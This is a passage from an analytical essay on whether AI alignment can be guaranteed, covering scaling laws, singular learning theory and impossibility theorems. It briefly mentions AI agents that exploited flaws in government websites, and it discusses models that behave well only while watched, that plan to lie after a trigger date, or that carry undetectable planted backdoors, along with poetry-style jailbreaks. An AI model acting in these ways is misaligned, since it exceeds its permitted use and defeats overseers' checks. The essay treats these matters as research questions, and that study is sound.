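L∞ is the loss that no model can avoid, since even a perfect predictor could not always guess the next word of a text. The rest is the reducible loss, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α is 0.1, doubling the size of the model multiplies the reducible loss by

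2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93

which removes about 7% of it. Halving the reducible loss takes ten doublings, or a model 1,024 times as large.

Researchers found these laws by experiment, and Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, propose an answer for the amount of data. Words far apart in a text are less related than neighbouring words. Suppose the correlation between words n places apart shrinks as n^(−β). In a text of P words, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P, so a model can detect only the real ones that are larger. It can therefore use words up to a distance of about

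n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

Suppose also that the avoidable uncertainty about the next word shrinks as n^(−γ) when a model can use the previous n words. Substituting n* for n gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of short stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured a γ of 0.325. If β were 1, a model would need four times as much training text to use context twice as long, which would multiply its reducible loss by 2^(−0.325), or about 0.80. The exponents they predicted from the measured values closely matched those of small language models they trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles.

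The formula has no constants to adjust, but Cagnetta and colleagues still needed trained networks to measure γ, because long sequences of words are too varied to count. They also assume that a model quickly learns the patterns within its range, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. Simon and colleagues regard the work as progress, but say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings. A researcher in the field writes in *thoughts on learning mechanics* that predicting the exponent correctly would suggest that theorists have found the right concepts, because this single number depends on the data, the network and the training algorithm together.

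### Settings that transfer and features that recur

The theory of wide networks has also produced a practical method for choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. The best rate normally falls as networks get wider, so a rate tuned on a narrow network is too high for a wide one. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, multiplies the learning rates and starting weights by fixed powers of the width. Theorists chose these powers so that neurons would keep adapting to the data even at infinite width. In tests on transformers that used μP, the best learning rate before scaling stayed nearly constant as the width grew. Developers can therefore tune the rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute, and use it for a wide one.

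The theory behind μP is asymptotic and does not fully explain why the recipe works so well at practical widths. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, calls such recipes the notable exception in a field with few practical results. It adds that engineers could have found them by experiment or with a toy model.

The remaining evidence is that different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different architectures have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models. If this holds widely, findings about one model could apply to others. But how similar two networks appear depends heavily on the measure, and researchers have not agreed on one.

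### What averages can offer alignment

Most of these laws describe averages over many weights or many examples. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds, because the bounds of older theories could not explain why deep networks work so well. Like the gas laws, their laws predict aggregate behavior and do not guarantee that a particular system won't fail.

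Such laws are enough for planning a training run, but alignment also depends on rare behavior. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one reply out of a million, and the loss on each such reply is 5 higher. The average loss rises by 0.000005, too little to notice as a departure from a scaling law. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* warns that an attacker may also be able to provoke such replies on purpose. ARC aims to estimate the probability of such failures, while learning mechanics has no method for doing so.

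Averages can still track some kinds of misbehaviour. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that in most cases, across experiments that included training a model on risky financial advice, misalignment increased logarithmically as the training loss fell. Changing the training schedule made little difference. A developer could use such a law to predict how much harm further training would do. But the researchers measured misalignment with questions they already knew would reveal it, so the scores would not reflect an unintended goal that none of the questions revealed.

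Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to help with safety mainly through mechanistic interpretability, the search for mechanisms inside trained networks. Researchers in this field usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, that a mechanism occupies a limited part of the network, that only a few mechanisms matter for any one input, and that complex mechanisms consist of simpler ones. If they look for a mechanism of deception and find none, the result is reassuring only if these assumptions hold for deception. A theory of training could show when the assumptions hold.

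Such a theory would first need exact definitions. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what a circuit is, meaning a part of a network that carries out some task. Simon and colleagues likewise list a formal definition of "feature" among their open problems. *Quick Paper Review* objects that learning mechanics does not try to understand the algorithms in a particular network, let alone audit that network. This is true of learning mechanics by itself, so any guarantee about a real system would have to come from interpretability. Learning mechanics would supply the reasons to trust interpretability's methods, so both sciences would have to succeed.

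### Why a simpler solution can win

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, addresses unintended goals more directly. It asks which solution a learner will prefer when several fit the data about equally well. Most of its results concern an ideal Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all the possible settings of the weights. After n examples, the probability of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to e^(−cost), where

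cost = nL + λ log n

L is the average loss per example, and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient λ measures the complexity of the solution, meaning how precisely the weights have to be set.

A network with a single weight w illustrates what λ means. After n examples, the learner can barely distinguish settings of w whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. If the loss is w², the settings within 1/n of the minimum loss form an interval of width 2/√n around zero, which is 0.02 after 10,000 examples. If the loss is w⁴, the curve is flatter at the bottom and the interval is 0.2 wide. The width shrinks as n^(−λ), where λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Because the flatter solution's interval is ten times as wide after 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner gives it correspondingly more probability.

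For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 5, while an exact solution has zero loss and a λ of 20.

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution | Cost of the exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 146 | 184 |
| 20,000 | 250 | 198 |
| 100,000 | 1,058 | 230 |

The two solutions are equally probable when 0.01n = 15 log n, which happens at about 14,000 examples. Before that point, the simple solution is more probable even though it makes errors. At 10,000 examples, 15 log n exceeds 0.01n by 38, so the simple solution is more than 10^16 times as probable. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the exact crossing point would be somewhat different.

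*Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions fit the data equally well, λ determines which one the learner favours. More examples of the same kind never reverse that preference. A system that behaves well only while developers are watching could have the same training loss as an aligned one, and the outcome would then depend on which of the two is simpler.

### The warning for alignment

Developers mostly try to align models by choosing training data, including examples of good behaviour and people's ratings of answers. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn that, because of the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, training may arrive at something simpler than aligned behaviour, even if only aligned behaviour fits the data perfectly. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a crude rule that gets most cases right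 may need far less precision in the weights. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make the problem worse, since compression also gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

The huge datasets behind today's models do not necessarily remove the danger. After ten trillion examples, log n is about 30. If the aligned solution's λ is higher by a million, the simpler solution still wins as long as its average loss is higher by less than

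1,000,000 × 30 / 10^13 = 0.000003

If a moral exception matters in one of every million examples, and getting it wrong adds 1 unit of loss on that example, then ignoring it raises the average loss by only 0.000001. The simpler solution could therefore ignore that exception and still be preferred. Nobody has measured such a difference in λ, but the calculation shows why rare cases are the easiest for a simpler solution to get wrong.

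The argument depends on whether ordinary training behaves like a Bayesian learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which small transformers had to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that relied on memorising the training problems. The theory predicts this order if further training has the same effect as more data. Here the simpler solution generalised better, so simplicity is not bad in itself. The theory describes a way misalignment could arise, but does not show that misaligned solutions are usually simpler than aligned ones.

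*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the warning to systems that learn from rewards. It points out that theoretical guarantees of alignment usually assume that training ends close enough to an optimal, safe policy, but a simpler policy outside that margin can be more probable than the optimal one. The theorems about debate are vulnerable to this problem because they require training to end very close to an equilibrium. AISI asks whether learning theory could detect that a model is stuck in a local minimum, where small changes no longer help although a better solution exists elsewhere. A reliable test for this would fill one of the gaps in a safety case based on debate.

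Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want researchers to learn how to read a network's internal structure and how to choose data that will produce a desired structure. If researchers could estimate λ for an intended solution and its likely rivals, they might predict which solution training would favour. But they would still need to identify the rivals, and one they missed could be simpler than any they considered.

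### Can the theory reach large models?

Simon and colleagues answer several objections, the first being that competent researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are now cheap and quick, that more people from more fields are working on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These are good reasons not to treat past failure as proof that no theory exists, but they do not show that one will appear. Successful predictions would be better evidence, and *Quick Paper Review* argues that the field has mostly explained things people already knew. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula is a partial exception, so far only for small models. The reviewer has since become slightly more positive about the field, especially its work on infinitely wide networks.

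Another objection is that large language models are too complicated for such a theory. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) call the theory of these models "disproportionately nascent" in *Beyond the Black Box*. The models can have trillions of weights, and they do things that smaller ones do not, such as learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Simon and colleagues accept that a full theory will take a long time, but say that "local theories" of single components can be useful before then. They are right about engineering, since μP saves money even if nobody understands the rest of the network. Their reply is weaker for a guarantee of alignment, because a failure can come from the parts that no local theory covers.

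Part of the complexity may lie in the data. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that sophisticated theories of learning still explain little about the best language models, which suggests that researchers should study the structure of the data instead. The reviewer answered that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want theories of both the learner and the data, but *thoughts on learning mechanics* reports that no existing theory of data is satisfying. This is a serious gap for alignment because the penalties in singular learning theory depend on the data as well as on the network.

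Critics also say that learning mechanics studies the wrong level, because people care about what a model does, not the statistics of its weights. Simon and colleagues describe three levels of study, with learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning, interpretability as its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as its psychology. They think all three will be necessary and that interpretability will connect the other two. The division is reasonable, but it puts learning mechanics farthest from the goals that alignment is concerned with, and nobody has yet connected the two.

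How much the physics can contribute depends on whether an unintended goal varies between training runs. The same commenter pointed out that some properties of a material are nearly the same in every sample, while others, such as breaking strength, can depend on the details of one piece. A general law might predict a goal that a training recipe almost always produces, but researchers would have to inspect each trained network for goals that depend on accidents of a single run. AISI lists as an open question how much a network's behaviour in new situations depends on its random starting weights.

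## What the impossibility theorems rule out

The theories described so far are incomplete, and some critics argue that mathematics already shows alignment cannot be guaranteed. Many of them rely on Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. A property of behaviour, such as never deleting a user's files without permission, is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no program can take the code of an arbitrary program and always correctly report whether that program has the property.

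### From halting to harm

The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining from a program's code and input whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in every case. Suppose some program H did. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

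Now suppose someone had a perfect checker V for the property about files. To find out whether a program M stops on an input i, they could write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Simulate M on i, without letting it touch any real files.
2. Delete all the user's files.

Q reaches the second step only if M stops, so V would report Q as harmful exactly when M stops on i. V would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so V does not exist. To extend the proof to other properties, the programmer replaces the second step with a program that differs in the relevant property from a program that never outputs anything.

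*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. The paper assumes people already have a judge, a program that correctly approves or rejects any output for a given input. Even then, no program can tell for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can take any program as input, always answers and is always right. People can still prove things about particular programs, as they have for the seL4 kernel. The theorem therefore counts against the aim of predicting every system, but leaves open the aim of building one that people understand.

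A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". A commenter on the online discussion *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* gives the example of the borrow checker in the programming language Rust. It looks for certain memory errors and rejects any ordinary program that it cannot show to be free of them. It also rejects some correct programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

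Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given formal system. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and delete all files if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the program is harmless, but by Gödel's theorem arithmetic cannot prove this. Developers can avoid such programs by choosing ones they can prove safe. This is harder with a trained network, because its developers choose the architecture but not the weights. Melo and colleagues conclude that the architecture itself should guarantee alignment, so that nobody has to check an arbitrary network afterwards.

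### Finite but too many to check

A network with fixed weights and bounded input escapes Rice's theorem. It performs a limited number of operations on each input and has finitely many inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all. For a model that reads 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of inputs is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Checking every input is theoretically possible but infeasible. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

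Even much simpler devices have too many possible inputs to check one by one. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has about 3 × 10^38. In 1994, Intel lost $475 million recalling Pentium processors that sometimes divided wrongly. It then turned to formal verification, which uses the structure of a circuit to prove that it works for all inputs at once. Melo and colleagues mention a related idea for neural networks. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and apply one linear formula within each, so a checker could examine the regions instead of the inputs. But 100 neurons that are each either on or off allow up to 2^100 combinations, so there may be too many regions to check as well.

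### Systems designed to halt

Melo and colleagues want developers to build AI systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. In their simplest design, a judge checks each output of a network, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed harmless answer. The judge therefore approves everything the system returns, whatever the network has learned, provided that both the network and the judge always halt. This design works like the gatekeepers in the Safeguarded AI programme and depends just as much on a good specification.

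The guarantee can fail for an AI agent that calls its network in a loop, because the agent may never stop even if each call does. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building in a counter, or some other mechanism, that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study each one. They regard something like 2^80 steps as tractable for the whole check, which would take a million computers, each performing a billion steps a second, about 38 years.

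Halting is also not enough to make other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues suggest that it is. Consider a program that takes a number n, simulates another program M for n steps, and deletes a file if M has stopped by then. It halts for every n, but it is harmless for every n only if M never stops, which no algorithm can decide for every M. Input size must therefore be limited as well as running time. With both limits a check is possible in principle, but an agent that reads 1,000 bits at each of 1,000 steps has 2^1,000,000 possible input histories.

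Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment checkable but does not ensure it. An agent's effects may also continue after it halts. If it schedules a bank transfer and then halts on time, the transfer still goes through.

### Limits on filters

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no guardrails can block every harmful prompt. The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a harmful prompt. For a large enough n, infinitely many of these statements are true, but a given checker cannot prove any of them. If it could, a short program could search for the first such proof and print the x it mentions. That program needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write if n is a million. It would output x despite being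 shorter than n bits, contradicting the proved statement.

The unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving any such statement. A filter that rejects every prompt lets no harmful one through, so the general conclusion cannot be right. The practical difficulty is blocking harmful prompts without blocking useful ones. Vassilev's examples of attacks, such as requests phrased as poetry or hidden in pictures made of keyboard characters, are better evidence of that difficulty than the theorem is. Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails.

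A simpler limit applies to training that only makes harmful replies less likely. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, point out that rescaling a positive probability never makes it zero. Dividing a probability of one in a million by a million still leaves one in a trillion. Such training therefore cannot guarantee that a model will never give a harmful reply, but this does not rule out a guarantee that the probability is below any chosen positive limit. In their experiments, filters with more computing power let fewer harmful replies through, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model. They identified harmful replies mainly by keywords, so some of those that got through may have been harmless. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant behaviours in a model that no feasible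 inspection will find.

### Can evidence ever show what a model has learned?

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, calls alignment "a fool's errand" for a reason that has nothing to do with computing time. Marcus Arvan is a philosopher, and the article, in Scientific American, summarises an argument from an academic paper. It has four steps:

1. A language model can meet endlessly many situations, so it could have learned any of infinitely many functions.
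2. Researchers can gather evidence from only a tiny part of these situations, whether they test the model or study its internal workings. They have never observed a model with real power over humanity.
3. Infinitely many misaligned functions fit any such evidence. "Tell humans the truth" fits everything observed before 2026, but so does "tell humans the truth until I gain power at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie".
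4. Researchers therefore cannot know which function a model has learned until it misbehaves.

That date has passed, but a later one would work just as well. Arvan concludes that AI can be adequately aligned only in the way people are, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour.

The second step leaves out the weights. A model's weights determine how it responds to every input, including inputs that nobody has tried, apart from any randomness in choosing words. If one model always tells the truth and another will lie after a certain date, their weights differ before that date. Researchers may lack a method for finding the difference, but the weights contain the evidence. For a model that keeps learning during use, researchers would also have to analyse how its weights will change.

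The move from the third step to the fourth proves too much, because if it showed that alignment is impossible, it would also show that no one can know a bridge will hold tomorrow. Everything people have observed about gravity also fits the theory that gravity will stop next year. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* treats Goodman's riddle as a challenge to knowledge in general.

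The post that opened the online discussion about infinite alternatives addresses this reply. It argues that people may assume nature follows simple rules but cannot assume the same of a language model, because training can have complicated, unintended consequences. The difference is real, and singular learning theory even suggests that a simpler solution could be the misaligned one. But the argument now depends on what training tends to produce, which researchers can investigate, so it is no longer a proof that holds regardless of what they find.

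The number of misaligned functions does not make misalignment likely either. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises a related argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward. It points out that the same reasoning would show that networks only memorise their training data. A set of 1,000 new pictures, each of a cat or a dog, can be labelled in about 10^301 ways, and only one is entirely correct. If training chose among these at random, a network would do no better than guessing, yet real networks label new pictures well.

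Arvan's remedy faces the same objection as alignment does. "Respond to deterrence" and "respond to deterrence until next January" fit the same evidence, so police and armies could not rely on an AI system's past responses either. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a finite set of tests, without further assumptions, cannot establish how a model will behave in every situation.

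### *The Alignment Trap*

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. The argument begins with what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox:

1. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour.
2. A safe system must follow rules that nobody can list in full.
3. To learn a rule, a system needs comprehensive examples of it.
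4. Producing comprehensive examples requires the complete knowledge of the rule that people lack.

The third step is wrong, because machine learning is useful precisely when a system learns more than its examples contain. If the third step were true, networks could not learn to translate new sentences.

Yao's claim that no system is both AI and safety-critical follows from two definitions. Safety-critical engineering requires a complete list of possible failures, and AI is technology for domains where no such list is possible. A neural network that controlled a water tank under a proven barrier function would not count as AI under these definitions, so it would not refute the claim. The claim therefore does not rule out a safe and useful system.

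Yao offers five kinds of mathematical result as confirmation. The first is that safe networks have measure zero, meaning they occupy no volume in the space of possible weights, as a line occupies no area in a square. The proof gives each network a safety margin and counts it as safe if the margin is at least ε. It assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights, but then states that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below ε. These statements conflict. If ε is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, continuity ensures that all networks with sufficiently close weights also have margins above 0.1. These safe networks fill a small ball with nonzero volume around the first network.

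Yao's own experiment also found safe systems. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the limit of 0.01. If safe policies had measure zero, random sampling would almost certainly have found none.

According to another theorem, training paths never reach the safe set. The theorem assumes that this set is thin and that training paths avoid thin sets. But training aims at particular targets, so it can approach a thin set, just as a ball rolling into a bowl approaches the bottom even though the bottom is a single point.

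To extend these results to systems that may sometimes fail, Yao mistakenly argues that every system meeting a loose limit on its error rate also meets a stricter one. In fact, every system meeting the stricter limit also meets the loose one, but not the other way around. For example, a system that fails 0.5% of the time meets a limit of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

The second result, that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, holds for systems that can represent any logical formula. Yao turns a formula with true-or-false variables into a system that acts safely exactly when the formula is true, so the system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables. A polynomial-time checker for such systems could therefore recognise every formula that is always true, which is impossible unless P equals NP. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule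 out fast proofs about many particular systems. It also does not establish the exponential growth in checking time that Yao's diagram shows.

Yao applies this result to a tolerance of one failure in a billion, but the proof covers only tolerances below 2^(−m), where m is the input length in bits. One in a billion is below that threshold only for inputs of 29 bits or fewer, and a computer can check all 537 million 29-bit inputs one by one. For longer inputs, about three billion tests on random inputs without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in a billion. Yao reasonably objects that a capable system may seek out the rare inputs on which it fails, and random testing would not protect against that.

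The other three results are weaker:

- **Learning from disasters.** Yao says that a system needs more than 1/p real examples to learn about a disaster with probability p. This is roughly right if it can learn only by waiting for disasters, but engineers also simulate them and calculate when they would occur.
- **Storing the rules.** Yao argues that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can hold, but estimates neither quantity. A related calculation finds that only 1 in 10^308 possible behaviours is safe for a system with ten input bits, because it assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe. If only ten of the 1,024 inputs required a particular answer, 1 in 1,024 behaviours would be safe.
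- **Training against safety.** Yao argues that training for capability generally reduces safety, because capability rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. This is a conjecture about training, with no proof.

Yao also states that for any countable list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. One counterexample is a technique that replaces any system it receives with one that always gives a safe default answer. The new system is useless, but it is aligned by Yao's definition. A theorem about useful systems would have to define usefulness and include it in the proof.

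Later in the paper, Yao writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility". One option Yao lists is to limit what AI systems can do so that formal guarantees remain feasible, which contradicts the claim that no such system can exist.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree. N agents exchange messages about M tasks until, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, their estimates differ by at most ε on every task. Nayebi proves that rational agents can reach agreement with a probability as close to 1 as they like, but that if the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large, the communication required is too, whatever method they use. For agents with limited computing power, the computation required by Nayebi's method also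 grows exponentially with the size of each task's space of possible states, even if the agents start with the same beliefs.

If a person had an independent preference about every combination of 50 yes-or-no features of a situation, stating all 2^50 preferences at one a second would take about 36 million years. If each feature affected the person's preferences separately, 50 answers might be enough. The bound is therefore a reason to prefer systems with a few well-chosen objectives, and theories that find structure in what people want. Agreement is also only part of alignment, since a system may know exactly what people want and still not pursue it.

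### Limits on use

Some people conclude that safeguards should apply to how people use AI. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, call hard guarantees from the technology "practically impossible". They base this on their experience with DBOT, a system of AI agents that values companies in the style of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. Damodaran gives the same valuation when asked again without new information, but DBOT's answers vary. About two thirds of them fall within 7% of the average. Dhar and Sedoc could reduce this variation but not eliminate it.

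Dhar and Sedoc want regulators to decide how much variation is acceptable for each use, with stricter limits in finance or mental health than in house design. An AI companion might have to verify users' ages and detect when a user is at risk. Such rules could prevent harm before there is a theory of alignment, but they also depend on guarantees. "Two thirds of valuations fall within 7% of the average" is a statistical guarantee, and someone has to show that it will continue to hold. A system with low variation can also repeat the same mistake every time. Rules about use are of limited help if an AI system exceeds its permitted use. Dhar and Sedoc cite agents from Anthropic that exploited flaws in government websites.

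The table compares the formal results. It leaves out Yao's measure-zero theorem, because its proof fails, and Arvan's argument, which is not a theorem about AI systems.

| Result | Assumptions | What it excludes | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory; a non-trivial property of behaviour | One checker that is always right and always answers | Proofs about particular programs; restricted classes; checkers that may answer "don't know"; systems built for proof |
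| coNP-completeness of verifying perfect safety | Systems that can represent any logical formula; P ≠ NP | A polynomial-time checker that is right about every such system | Fast proofs for systems with helpful structure; statistical limits on failure rates |
| Unprovable statements about program length | A fixed, sound checker | Proofs that certain prompts have no short program | Filters that block harmful prompts, at some cost in useful ones |
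| Rescaling of probabilities | Training that never reduces a positive probability to zero | A guarantee that a possible reply will never occur | Any positive limit on its probability; filters that remove the reply |
| Lower bound on the cost of agreement | Agents must agree on every task, with high probability | Cheap agreement on exponentially many distinct tasks or among exponentially many agents | Affordable agreement on a few objectives, if each task is small enough |

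## Why future guarantees cannot be specified in advance

The impossibility theorems leave many guarantees possible, so someone might suggest choosing one now, writing it down exactly and leaving the proof to later researchers. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt that people can plan future knowledge in this way. Popper was attacking historicism, the view that scientific laws allow people to predict the course of history, as Marx hoped to do. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*:

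1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper defends it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known how the internet would work, that knowledge would have belonged to 1957. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources but could not have known what later generations would learn about producing food.

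Popper admitted that this reason is not a logical proof, but claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, if a computer could work out on Monday the result it will reach on Friday, it would already have that result on Monday. A faster computer might predict a slower one's results, but it would then reach those results first, and nobody would have predicted its own.

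Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now. It does not follow that any such knowledge will turn up, or that people cannot predict some of what later generations will believe. Similarly, a teacher who told a class that they cannot answer the questions they cannot answer would be right even if they could answer every question. The article still considers large surprises likely, because there have been so many. Step 2 then rests on experience, which also includes some successful forecasts.

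### Foreseeing the form of an answer

Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set, according to Mises Wire. Some predictions are more detailed. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev saw a gap below aluminium in the periodic table and predicted an element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density of 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre.

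Sometimes people can even prove that an answer exists before anyone finds it. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. No game can end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. John Nash proved that the first player has one, but his proof doesn't show which moves to make. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then copy that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

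Specifying a guarantee in advance means stating its system, property, assumptions and strength before anyone has grounds for believing it. Mathematicians do something similar when they state a conjecture. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994 using mathematics that did not exist in Fermat's time. Popper's argument explains why Fermat's contemporaries could not have had Wiles's proof, but Fermat could still state the theorem because the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. Specifying a guarantee for AI in advance therefore depends on already having the concepts to state it.

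### What is missing for AI

A theorem has to describe the things it covers, and the AI systems that most need a guarantee do not exist yet. A proof that all networks of a certain type with fixed weights have some property would not cover later systems that keep changing their weights during use. Even short-term plans can fail to anticipate how AI will change. ARIA dropped a strand of its programme within two years because AI had advanced faster than the programme's director expected.

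Alignment also lacks an agreed definition. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to delete all photos more than ten years old, and the agent finds that they include the only pictures of the user's late mother. An aligned agent deletes them if alignment means following instructions, but asks first if it means doing what the user would want on reflection. Whoever writes the specification has to choose between these meanings and cannot derive the choice from mathematics.

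Honesty is a narrower property, but researchers have not settled its definition either. The theorem about prover-estimator debate concerns correct answers, so it guarantees nothing about questions the system cannot answer correctly. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for a definition of honesty that requires only the system's best guess. It initially suggests that a system is honest if no small circuit, a kind of simple test, can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. Such a test might pick out answers that the system knew were false. But a system that was honestly mistaken about most of chemistry might also fail this definition, because "is the question about chemistry?" is a simple test that picks out wrong answers.

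Some of the necessary concepts may not exist yet. AISI suspects that formalising the right ones could suddenly make intractable problems approachable, as entropy did for information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable a source is. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits per toss

so nobody can compress records of 10,000 tosses to much less than 4,700 bits on average. Before Claude Shannon defined entropy in 1948, engineers could not have stated this limit, let alone proved it.

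Concepts like this tend to appear along with the first constructions that use them. According to the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit that wants to design safety into AI systems from the start, "definitions and constructions develop together" in modern cryptography, because researchers can discover which concept they needed by inventing a protocol, and can be forced to restate a goal by proving it impossible. As Rob Bensinger remarks in the comments on riceissa's post, people who are still confused can hardly say "what a process of getting less confused is likely to look like". Popper's reasoning applies to concepts too, since someone who could describe the clearer concept would already have it.

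### Secrecy at an affordable price

The history of cryptography shows how a guarantee can change as its concepts develop. In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, gave an exact definition of perfect secrecy. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted text c should learn nothing about the message m:

P(m | c) = P(m) for every m and c

The one-time pad achieves this. Suppose the message is 1011 and the key is 0110. The sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, which gives 1101. If the key is random, an eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about which of the 16 possible messages was sent.

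Perfect secrecy requires long keys, however. Lecture notes from Boston University prove Shannon's result that any perfectly secret scheme needs at least as many keys as messages. Suppose the possible messages are "attack", "wait" and "retreat", and there are only two keys. An intercepted text can then stand for at most two messages, so the eavesdropper can rule out the third. To send any possible one-gigabyte file, two people therefore need a one-gigabyte key, which they must share secretly beforehand and use only once. Strangers communicating over a network have no way to share such a key beforehand.

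Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, replaced perfect secrecy with secrecy against adversaries whose computing power is polynomially bounded. In an equivalent modern form, their condition says that for any two messages m₀ and m₁ and any polynomial-time program A that outputs 0 or 1,

| Pr[A(E(m₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(E(m₁)) = 1] | is negligible

where E encrypts a message, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. The encrypted text may contain full information about the message, as long as no feasible computation can extract it.

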